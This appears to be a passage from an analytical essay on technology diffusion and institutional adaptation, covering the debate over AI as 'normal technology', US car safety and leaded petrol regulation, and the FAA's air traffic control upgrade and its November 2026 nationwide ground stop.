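The method gave impossible answers for 394 of the 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology with enough data, such as a country adopting a machine more than ten years before its invention. The results use only the 836 pairs with plausible and precise estimates. The economists also took the trend and the strength of the bend from American data and assumed that both held everywhere, which worked badly for telegraphs and passenger railways. Even among the accepted estimates, the lags have a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average of 45 years is a poor predictor of the lag in any particular case.

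Newer technologies spread sooner. On average, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this trend arises because the data stop in 2003, so they cannot include a country that would take forty years to adopt the internet. But the trend was almost the same for technologies invented before 1950, where this problem is much smaller, so most of it is probably real.

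In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extend this work to 31 technologies. They estimate an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure has the same weakness as the internet figure, since too little time has passed for the longest lags to appear in the data.

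They also measured how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This gap has widened for older technologies, even though the lag in first adoption has shrunk, but it shows signs of narrowing for technologies from after 2000. A technology can arrive in a country long before it is heavily used there. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980.

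### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

If factories needed forty years to reorganise, and an average country needed 45 years just to start using a new technology, then legislatures would seem to have plenty of time. On this view, the argument about dependence compares slow institutions with unrealistically fast adoption.

The objection is partly right. Most American states passed workmen's compensation laws within about ten years of the first one. An institution that moved that fast could have dealt with a problem in factory electrification well before unit drive became common.

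An institution can use only the time between noticing a problem and the point at which abandoning the technology becomes expensive. In 1889 there was almost no problem to notice, though there was plenty of time to act. If a legislature had become concerned in 1909, when motors supplied a quarter of factory power, and had taken ten years to act, the share would already have been 53%. After twenty years it would have been 78%, and many firms would have moved into buildings without line shafts. Collingridge's dilemma applies here because adoption was slow over the whole forty years but quick during the period when anyone would have had evidence to act on.

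Countries that adopt later have even less time to adapt, although they can learn from the pioneers. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. It can also copy any rules the pioneer has made by then.

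The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the objection its best-known current form in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of applications and the adoption of those applications each have their own pace. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades, because organisations and regulators limit how quickly adoption can happen. They also doubt that scores on tests and exams predict economic effects. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform society with "Over decades".

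According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison is a fair measure of first use, but generative AI counts as having reached a country once a few people there have opened a web page.

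Two of the four causes that delayed electric power hardly apply to such a service. A firm can use a chatbot on the computers it already owns, so it has no old equipment to write off, and it can start with a cheap subscription. The other two may still apply, because someone has to work out how a claims department or a school should run if software does part of the work, and few people have done it before. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in a later guide to their essay. According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, people can get access to AI tools instantly, but integrating them into work takes time.

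So fast adoption does not refute their view, and electrification shows how far adoption can run ahead of reorganisation. A survey of whether firms use AI would count an office where one person drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around automated decisions. A count of weekly users has the same limitation, and it also mixes work with homework and recipes. In 1900, a similar survey of factories would have put Taftville's basement motors in the same category as a plant designed around electric power. Even a measure of the amount of use can mislead, since motors supplied 53% of factory power in 1919 but most electrified factories probably still used shafts. Measuring reorganisation requires checking whether firms have changed their layout, jobs and order of work, and whether they still keep the old equipment.

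Slow reorganisation is less reassuring about dependence than about economic upheaval, because an organisation can come to depend on a technology before reorganising around it. The Taftville mill had reorganised almost nothing, yet when its motor stopped, 1,200 looms stopped too. The danger was limited because the old shafts were still there and an engine could turn them. In office work the fallback is often the staff's own ability, which can fade without any change in the organisation chart. The city with automated payroll kept the same department, deadlines and payslips while it lost its clerks. An economist who found no jump in productivity at such an office could conclude that the technology had not yet had much effect.

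Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also question the comparison with earlier technologies. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may come gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, points out that people moved to work that needed brain power when machines took over muscle power, and asks what they would move to if machines took over brain power too. That question depends on abilities that AI may or may not acquire. David and Wright gave a more general warning in 1999, when economists were comparing computers with electric power. They thought the history of electricity could show why a technology might take decades to bring benefits, but could not be used to predict how computers would develop, because that would depend on decisions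 people had yet to make.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments both to improve resilience and to promote the spread of AI. These goals can conflict. If slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, a government that speeds it up leaves them less time, and it would need to fund fallbacks while people still remember how to do the work.

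## The motor car, road deaths and leaded petrol

Americans took up the car faster than their factories took up unit drive. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a Federal Highway Administration table, lists about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.7 million in 1930, roughly one for every five people. Congress did not authorise general safety standards for new cars until 1966, and the first federal limits on lead in petrol came in 1973. By then much of the country had arranged its homes, jobs and shops on the assumption that people would drive.

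### A country built around driving

During the Second World War many Americans could still manage with less driving. The government rationed tyres and petrol, and the distance people drove fell by 38%, from 334 billion miles in 1941 to 208 billion in 1943. Many cities still had trams, and many workers lived within walking distance of a job or a bus route.

After the war, public spending and private choices made the car harder to do without. In the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, Congress authorised about $25 billion for a 41,000-mile network of motorways, with the federal government paying 90% of the cost. A trust fund reserved fuel taxes for roads, so more driving raised more money to build them, a clear source of technological momentum. According to census figures, 23% of Americans lived in suburbs in 1950, 38% in 1970 and half in 2000. The share of workers who walked or took public transport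 to work fell from about 22% in 1960 to less than 8% in 2000.

The oil embargo of 1973 made petrol scarce and its price jumped, yet Americans drove only 2.5% less in 1974 than in 1973. This drop is hard to compare with the war, because the government didn't ration petrol to motorists in 1974, and people may put up with more in wartime. But it is consistent with fewer households by then having another way to get to work.

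### Why safety policy concentrated on drivers

Researchers knew by the 1940s that a vehicle's design could determine whether its occupants survived a crash. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, an American who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand very large forces for an instant if something spreads the load and gives way. By the same reasoning, a car could protect people if it held them in place and had no hard edges for them to hit. DeHaven later led research at Cornell University into which parts of a vehicle injured people. In 1954 John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, wore a harness on a rocket sled that reached over 600 miles per hour, and survived its sudden stop. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point seat belt in 1959.

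American policy still concentrated on preventing crashes, mainly through better roads, driver education and traffic policing. This was reasonable in part, since most crashes involve a driver's mistake, but the injuries can have a separate cause, such as a steering column that crushes the driver's chest. Police investigated crashes to find out who had broken the law, so their records contained plenty about speeding and drink but little about what had caused the injuries. Carmakers had an interest in keeping attention on drivers, and they helped to fund road safety organisations that did so.

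Carmakers also believed that safety did not sell. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, and Chevrolet outsold it that year. This became a common argument in the industry, but it was poor evidence about what buyers wanted because the two makes differed in many other ways.

The politics changed as annual road deaths rose 40%, from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on road safety in 1965, and that November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Chevrolet Corvair and the industry's approach to design. ABC 17 News recounts that Nader also blamed the federal government for lax standards that meant drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal added a personal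 conflict to a technical subject, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

The adaptation lag was 24 years counting from DeHaven's study, but only about ten months of that came after Nader's book. Getting legislators to start took most of the time, as it had with workmen's compensation.

The first standards took effect in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main devices the government required in this period: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Most of these work without any effort from the driver, but seat belts must be fastened, and no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, so the lag for the most important device was closer to 42 years.

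### Whether roads were already becoming safer

Sceptics of the 1966 Act point out that driving had been getting safer for decades before it. Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, argues that rising incomes and buyers' demand for safety had already produced safer cars, safer driving and fewer deaths per mile. The FHWA figures show the fall in deaths per mile. The last column of this table adds deaths per resident, calculated from census population estimates.

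| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 10.5 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 | 12 |
| 1930 | 26.7 | 206 | 31,204 | 15.12 | 25 |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 458 | 33,186 | 7.24 | 22 |
| 1966 | 93.9 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 | 26 |
| 2024 | 297.5 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 12 |

The early rates are approximate. For 1923, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the Federal Highway Administration gives 21.02. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025 and a rate of 1.10. The agency estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 in the first half of 2025, according to FOX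 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

The death rate per mile fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, an average of 3.2% a year. It fell by 80% between 1966 and 2025, but over a longer period, so the average yearly decline after the Act was slower, at 2.7%. Before the Act, towns, states and private firms had been adapting by building better roads, licensing drivers and improving cars. Since the rate was already falling without federal rules, those rules may not explain the whole decline since 1966.

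But the rate, which had been falling, reached 4.92 in 1961 and then rose by 12% over the next five years. This may be partly because the large post-war generation had begun to drive, in which case some of the rise would have reversed on its own.

Deaths per mile also don't reflect that dependence on cars leads people to drive more. Each mile was much safer in 1966 than in 1930, but a resident's chance of dying on the road in a given year was about the same, because the distance driven had more than quadrupled. The extra miles also brought benefits, so the column on residents does not prove that Americans were worse off.

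In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, tried to separate the effect of safer vehicles from everything else. He started from recorded deaths and estimated how many more people would have died without each device. If 1,000 unbelted drivers would die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would reduce the deaths to 879, three-point belts to 510 and front air bags to 381.

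Kahane added up such estimates and found that safety devices prevented less than 1% of potential deaths among vehicle occupants in 1966 and 56% in 2012. The biggest gains followed the belt-use laws of the 1980s, when the number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. The low figure for 1966 suggests that the long decline before then owed little to the kind of crash protection DeHaven had in mind. However, the model uses 1960 technology as its baseline, so it can't measure what earlier improvements such as better brakes contributed.

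Carmakers would also have introduced some of the later devices without a law. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, separate what manufacturers did voluntarily from what they did because of federal requirements, and attribute 63% of the net benefits to the requirements. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. If carmakers would have supplied over a third of the benefit anyway, that headline figure probably gives the law too much credit. (All three estimates also come from the agency or its staff, who have some interest in the answer.)

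### Peltzman's claim about riskier driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new devices. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate the death rate without regulation, and his estimate was no higher than the actual rate. His explanation was that drivers took more risks because they felt safer, so the rules saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

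Kahane assumed that people would have driven the same way with or without the devices, so these figures cannot show whether the devices changed how people drove. Studies that looked for such changes differ on the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the protection from the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of the effect. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, judged it large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests had found some offsetting, but had used aggregate data, which cannot follow individual drivers.

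Belt laws offer a better test because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant support for Peltzman's theory. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 5 to 9% where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The effects were weaker and less certain where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

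If belted drivers were taking more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Anderson and colleagues found no such increase in their main results. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four versions of the analysis showed an increase after states tightened an existing seat-belt law, so belted drivers may still have taken more risks.

Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), but he still defends the idea that people change their behaviour in response to safety rules. That idea has held up better than his claim that this response cancelled the rules' whole benefit.

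### Leaded petrol and the delay in measuring harm

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engine knock, a form of uncontrolled burning that wastes power and can damage an engine. Carmakers could then build engines that compressed the fuel more and got more power from it. Alcohol also reduced knock, but a driver needed far more of it per gallon, and General Motors could not control its use through patents as it could with lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

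Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the lead additive made there. Several places banned the fuel, its makers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference. He then appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause harm that its few months of work could not detect, and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed, but the government did not pay for a long-term study.

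For the next forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on industry money. Kehoe found lead in people who had little contact with cars, including Mexican villagers, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also held that it did no harm below a fairly high threshold. He may have sincerely believed both claims, but his comparison group had also been exposed to lead, because people had been spreading it through mining, pottery and paint for centuries.

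Kehoe also held that critics should prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel, a position that resembled ordinary scientific caution. But few people outside the industry had the money to look for proof. Organised interests can therefore delay a response without hiding or faking results. It may be enough for them to pay for the research that gets done, if nobody pays for research that might reveal a problem.

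Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe, who had treated typical lead levels as natural. Patterson had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and from ordinary equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their blood as they would naturally. This was an estimate of exposure, so it did not prove harm on its own. Stronger evidence of harm came in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

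The first big push away from leaded petrol came from efforts to reduce other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in exhaust pollution, and carmakers made these cuts by fitting catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now had a commercial reason to want lead out of the fuel. Industry opposition to a change can weaken quickly when firms' interests diverge.

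The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl challenged them in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, as lead in petrol declined, a national health survey recorded a 37% fall in average blood lead, the kind of measurement regulators had lacked in 1925. The EPA then cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 grams by January 1986, and the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in the United States in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

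The adaptation lag depends on where one starts counting.

| Years from | First US limits (1973) | Near-removal in the US (1986) | US ban for road vehicles (1996) | Last country stops (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1925 conference | 48 | 61 | 71 | 96 |
| Patterson's 1965 paper | 8 | 21 | 31 | 56 |

The later starting point, 1965, is more defensible. The deaths of 1924 proved a danger to factory workers but did not show what much smaller doses did to everyone else. Yet starting in 1965 leaves out forty years in which governments could have sought that evidence and mostly did not. When the people who profit from a product also control research on it, measuring the lag from the first good evidence can make institutions look quicker than they were.

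Engines built for leaded petrol also slowed its phase-out. High-compression engines needed fuel that resisted knock, and in many older engines lead deposits protected the valve seats (the metal rings that the valves close against) from wear. The EPA allowed a small amount of lead in petrol after 1986 partly for these engines. Filling stations sold leaded and unleaded petrol side by side while old cars wore out, so most drivers switched when they next bought a car. Refiners had to invest in other ways of preventing knock, but motorists could keep driving throughout.

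### Repairing a system and leaving it

Seat belts and unleaded petrol were repairs that each dealt with a particular harm while people went on using the car for the same journeys. To leave the system, people would have had to make those journeys some other way, or live where they did not need to make them.

Safety improvements to cars spread as fast as people replace their cars. By 2012 all new American cars had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, but only about a fifth of cars on the road had it. Most of the fleet changes within about twenty years, but the rules themselves can take longer. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports that NHTSA has delayed its deadline for automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles by two years. NHTSA expected the measure to prevent 362 deaths once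 fully in force.

Houses last much longer than cars, and street layouts usually outlast the houses. A family in a suburb with no bus service would have to move to stop driving, and if many families tried to move at once, there would not be enough homes near shops and public transport. A city can add a bus route in a few months, but the service will be expensive and slow if passengers live far apart. Many suburban households therefore have no other way to get to work every day, although working from home is a partial alternative for people who can do it.

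American suburbs may not be a failure to adapt, since much of their present pattern appears to reflect a lasting preference. Americans bought tens of millions of cars before the 1956 highway programme, and many people wanted a larger house, a garden and the freedom to travel when they liked. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 57% of Americans would prefer a community with larger houses further apart, even if schools, shops and restaurants were several miles away.

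The same survey found that 42% would prefer smaller houses within walking distance of those places, although fewer than one in twelve of the country's workers walk or take public transport to work. People did not choose between these options on equal terms, because federal money favoured motorways, many local zoning rules allowed only detached houses, and many towns required builders to provide parking. People who grew up with cars may also value driving more because they have known little else, so a survey can't fully separate preference from habit.

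Liebowitz and Margolis considered a lock-in harmful if a feasible alternative would have left people better off. Such an alternative probably existed for the minority who want to live with less driving, since changes to zoning and transport spending could have given them more choice without forcing the majority to move. The case is weaker for the 57%, because many of them might choose the car again even though they depend on it heavily.

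## Air traffic control in the United States: replacing a system that cannot be switched off

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has to keep old and new equipment working side by side. A single network connects all of it, so a fault at one site can affect others. American filling stations also sold leaded and unleaded petrol side by side for years, but a mistake at one pump did not stop cars in the next state. On 13 November 2026, a technician was installing a router, a device that passes data between parts of a network, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. That afternoon, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours.

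### What the system does

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, so they need to know where each one is, where it is going and how to reach its pilot. Radar supplies the positions. Computers match each position to a flight and its planned route, and radio sites carry the controllers' voices to the pilots. Towers handle aircraft at an airport, approach facilities handle those nearby, and 22 regional centres handle those at high altitude.

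Each flight passes from one facility to the next, and a controller's radio or radar may be hundreds of miles away, so a telecommunications network has to connect all these sites. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, says it carries every clearance to a pilot, every radar return and every weather update.

The system handles up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Controllers can work without radar, but only if pilots can report their positions by radio, and they must leave much larger gaps between aircraft. With radar, a usual minimum gap at cruising height is five nautical miles. Without it, a standard gap between two aircraft on the same route is ten minutes, or 80 nautical miles for a jet flying at 480 knots. Controllers can also separate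 aircraft by height and route, so capacity would fall less than sixteenfold, but they still could not fit anything like today's traffic into the same sky.

### Forty years of replacement programmes

The FAA has been trying to modernise these systems since the 1980s, with results that GAO calls limited. Its first big attempt, the Advanced Automation System, was supposed to give controllers new computers and displays, but the agency abandoned most of it in 1994. Senator Tammy Duckworth still cited it and its successor as a reason lawmakers are wary of new funding requests, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*.

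The successor, NextGen, began in 2003 and was meant to move air traffic control from radar to satellites. By the end of 2024 it had delivered about 16% of its expected benefits, according to an inspector general's audit covered in Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025). The project cost $15 billion, part of a broader $36 billion effort. NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals* reports that several of the main objectives are delayed until 2030 or later.

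The audit's figure measures benefits, not installed equipment. AVweb's *What Happened?* notes that NextGen did bring satellite surveillance and better digital communications, and attributes the shortfall to poor planning, outdated cost estimates, staff shortages and repeated delays. FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* describes how the FAA also narrowed its aims from transforming the system to improving it in small steps.

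In 2023 the FAA rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable, for reasons such as outdated functions and a lack of spare parts, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024). The FAA rated another 54 potentially unsustainable, bringing the total to 76% of its systems. GAO considered 17 of the unsustainable systems especially concerning. As of May 2024, four of these had no replacement project, and the planned replacements for the others were at least six to ten years away. Some projects would take ten to thirteen years.

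In May 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a much faster programme, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, and two months later Congress gave it $12.5 billion. The first phase replaces communications, radar, weather and training systems, and the FAA plans to finish it by December 2028. New voice radios are due nine years earlier than under the previous plan. The FAA's technology chief, Rebecca Guy, said such work usually takes 10 to 20 years but the agency now has to do it in three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist*. A second phase, which has no start or completion date, would add new software to track aircraft and manage traffic and would cost about $10.2 billion, not counting buildings.

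Auditors agreed that the work was urgent but doubted the planning. In September 2026 GAO reported that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the new systems' lifetime cost and no master schedule linking the 11,389 separate project schedules for the first phase. Crews from different projects were due to work at the same sites, and their dates had generally not been coordinated to limit disruption to controllers.

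GAO concluded that the FAA was "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty and potential disruptions" (quoted in Shepardson, 2026, *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms*). The day after the report came out, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford put the cost of the first phase at $16 billion, according to AVweb's *Bedford*. The FAA had earlier estimated that installing the systems would cost $10.6 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same items.

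### The failure of 13 November 2026

Bedford gave the FAA's fullest account of the failure to a House committee on 1 December, as WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports. An L3Harris technician had first tried to install the router at El Dorado on 21 October and failed. The router was meant to translate between older parts of the network and newer digital equipment, as part of a change from copper wire to optical fibre. When the technician returned on 13 November, it still did not configure itself properly. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, and he forced the installation through. Signals then flooded a backup copper line and spread across the network.

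The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to an FAA update covered in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Older routers, which also carried radar and radio data, became unstable. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres intermittently lost radar and radio signals, sometimes on both their main and backup lines. The problem also affected several approach facilities. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m., according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026), and lifted it at 8:15 p.m.

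About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. They landed safely because the outage was partial. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers and pilots used those, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports. By 7:05 p.m. at least 827 flights had diverted, including 670 that returned to their departure airports, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop* (2026). The FAA let urgent medical, police and military flights continue.

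To stabilise the network, L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a similar router had been installed about three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 routers of the same type.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, equal to more than a quarter of a busy day's traffic. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132. The FAA's figure for major airlines alone was 9,082, so smaller operators probably account for most of the gap. The ground stop did not cause all of these cancellations. Over three days the total passed 18,000 and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

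### Whose fault it was

On the first evening, officials said that new technology had overloaded old equipment. Duffy stressed that none of the newly deployed equipment had gone down, and he blamed Congress for not providing more money. The next day he said that investigators did not know whether the router was faulty or badly installed, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). By 2 December he was telling a Senate panel that the failure was "our vendor's error". Bedford's account the day before was slightly different, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Duffy blamed the router's configuration, while Bedford described a bad installation on a flawed line and said that the failure had also exposed a dormant weakness in the network's design.

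L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by the recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new router, said that its device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked it for new software. People familiar with the matter said the request went to Cisco, which made the older routers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by the Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

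Cisco concluded in its own analysis that L3Harris had put Juniper routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when such routers belong at its centre, and had prolonged the problem by being slow to detect it. Cisco had an interest in clearing its own equipment, but Duffy agreed that Cisco and Juniper equipment can work together if set up properly.

The parties also disagree about the evidence. Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over its logs from the day. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but did not have its own copy.

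These explanations could all be correct, because the failure may have required a hidden fibre fault, a router with the wrong settings for its place in the network, and older routers with no protection against a flood of data. The findings are still preliminary, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to examine both the contractor's work and the FAA's supervision of it.

### Why the upgrade itself adds risk

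The FAA has to keep its existing communications services running for controllers while technicians install and test the replacements, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?* (2026) explains. Many connected radars and radios were designed for the older kind of line, so new wiring alone is not enough. For years, therefore, the network contains old equipment, new equipment and devices that translate between them. Even if engineers have thoroughly tested the old and new parts separately, each site can combine them in a way that nobody has tried.

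Officials said L3Harris had installed this type of Juniper device in the network at least 68 times before without causing any problems. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if one installation in fifty caused a serious failure, the chance of 68 in a row without one would be $0.98^{68}$, or about 25%.

The risk of another national failure also depends on how many installations remain. L3Harris told senators that the change involves converting 3,648 routers, of which 69 were in operation, according to AVweb's *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop*. If engineers learned nothing along the way, even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per router would mean about a 30% chance of at least one more national failure before the remaining 3,579 were converted. The FAA has since switched off the function involved and suspended further installations,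 according to Travel Noire (2026), so this particular fault is much less likely to recur, though other combinations may have faults of their own.

(These counts also show how much a progress report depends on what it measures. In November L3Harris had converted over 70% of the planned copper connections, but fewer than 2% of the routers were in operation.)

Keeping the old network is also risky. The FAA was replacing the copper line at El Dorado because the line was about to be discontinued, and telephone companies are withdrawing such services generally. Bedford said that the network breaks somewhere every day, usually without disrupting flights because there are backups. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he told the House committee that some FAA sites still use floppy disks and that workers sometimes 3D-print parts for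 obsolete machines. If, hypothetically, keeping the old network carried a 5% chance of a national failure each year and replacing it carried a 30% chance in total, replacement would be safer for anyone planning more than six years ahead. An official who expected to leave in two years might still prefer to wait.

Failures were already frequent before November. Every row of the table except the last is based on *Factbox-Old air traffic control equipment regularly disrupts US flights* (Catchpole, 2026).

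| Date | Area | What went wrong | Flights affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Nationwide | Contractors accidentally deleted files in the pilot-notice system | Over 10,000 delayed or disrupted |
| 9 May 2025 | Newark | An approach facility had a 90-second outage | 380 delayed, 141 cancelled |
| September 2025 | Dallas | An approach facility lost its data service | Over 1,800 delayed, hundreds cancelled |
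| September 2026 | New York to Washington | Main and backup data links failed at an approach facility | About 9,500 delayed or cancelled |
| November 2026 | Nationwide | A router installation flooded the network | Over 18,000 cancelled in three days |

In both the January 2023 and November 2026 failures, a contractor's mistake in one place stopped departures everywhere, and people first feared a cyberattack. But the system that failed in 2023 only sends pilots warnings of hazards such as closed runways. Controllers kept their radar and radios, and the stop lasted 90 minutes.

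Other organisations also had trouble with changes to live systems that November. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week of the ground stop. Microsoft cited a server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix, Apple cited an internal update, and the NSA cited scheduled maintenance. Officials said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them.

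Some of the changes were security repairs. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA's outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The cluster of outages may be partly coincidence, since large organisations often have them and people look for others after a famous one.

### Weighing the causes

Lack of money partly explains why the equipment was so old. The FAA is now replacing routers that are about 25 years old and that it was supposed to replace in 2006. L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, blamed the Dallas failure of 2025 on the government's failure to invest in new lines, but the FAA said L3Harris had not made sure the backups were in place.

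A shortage of money only partly explains forty years of disappointing programmes. NextGen cost billions and delivered a sixth of its intended benefits. At the December hearing, lawmakers pointed out that the FAA had not yet used billions of the $12.5 billion from 2025. Bedford answered that about $3.5 billion was for later expenses such as buildings, and that other large payments were not yet due. Duffy said that the $12.5 billion did not include a new telecommunications network. After the ground stop, he raised his request for further funds from $30 billion to $50 billion. About $10 billion of that would go to upgrading the system and most of the rest to buildings such as airport towers, which would not have prevented a failure like this one.

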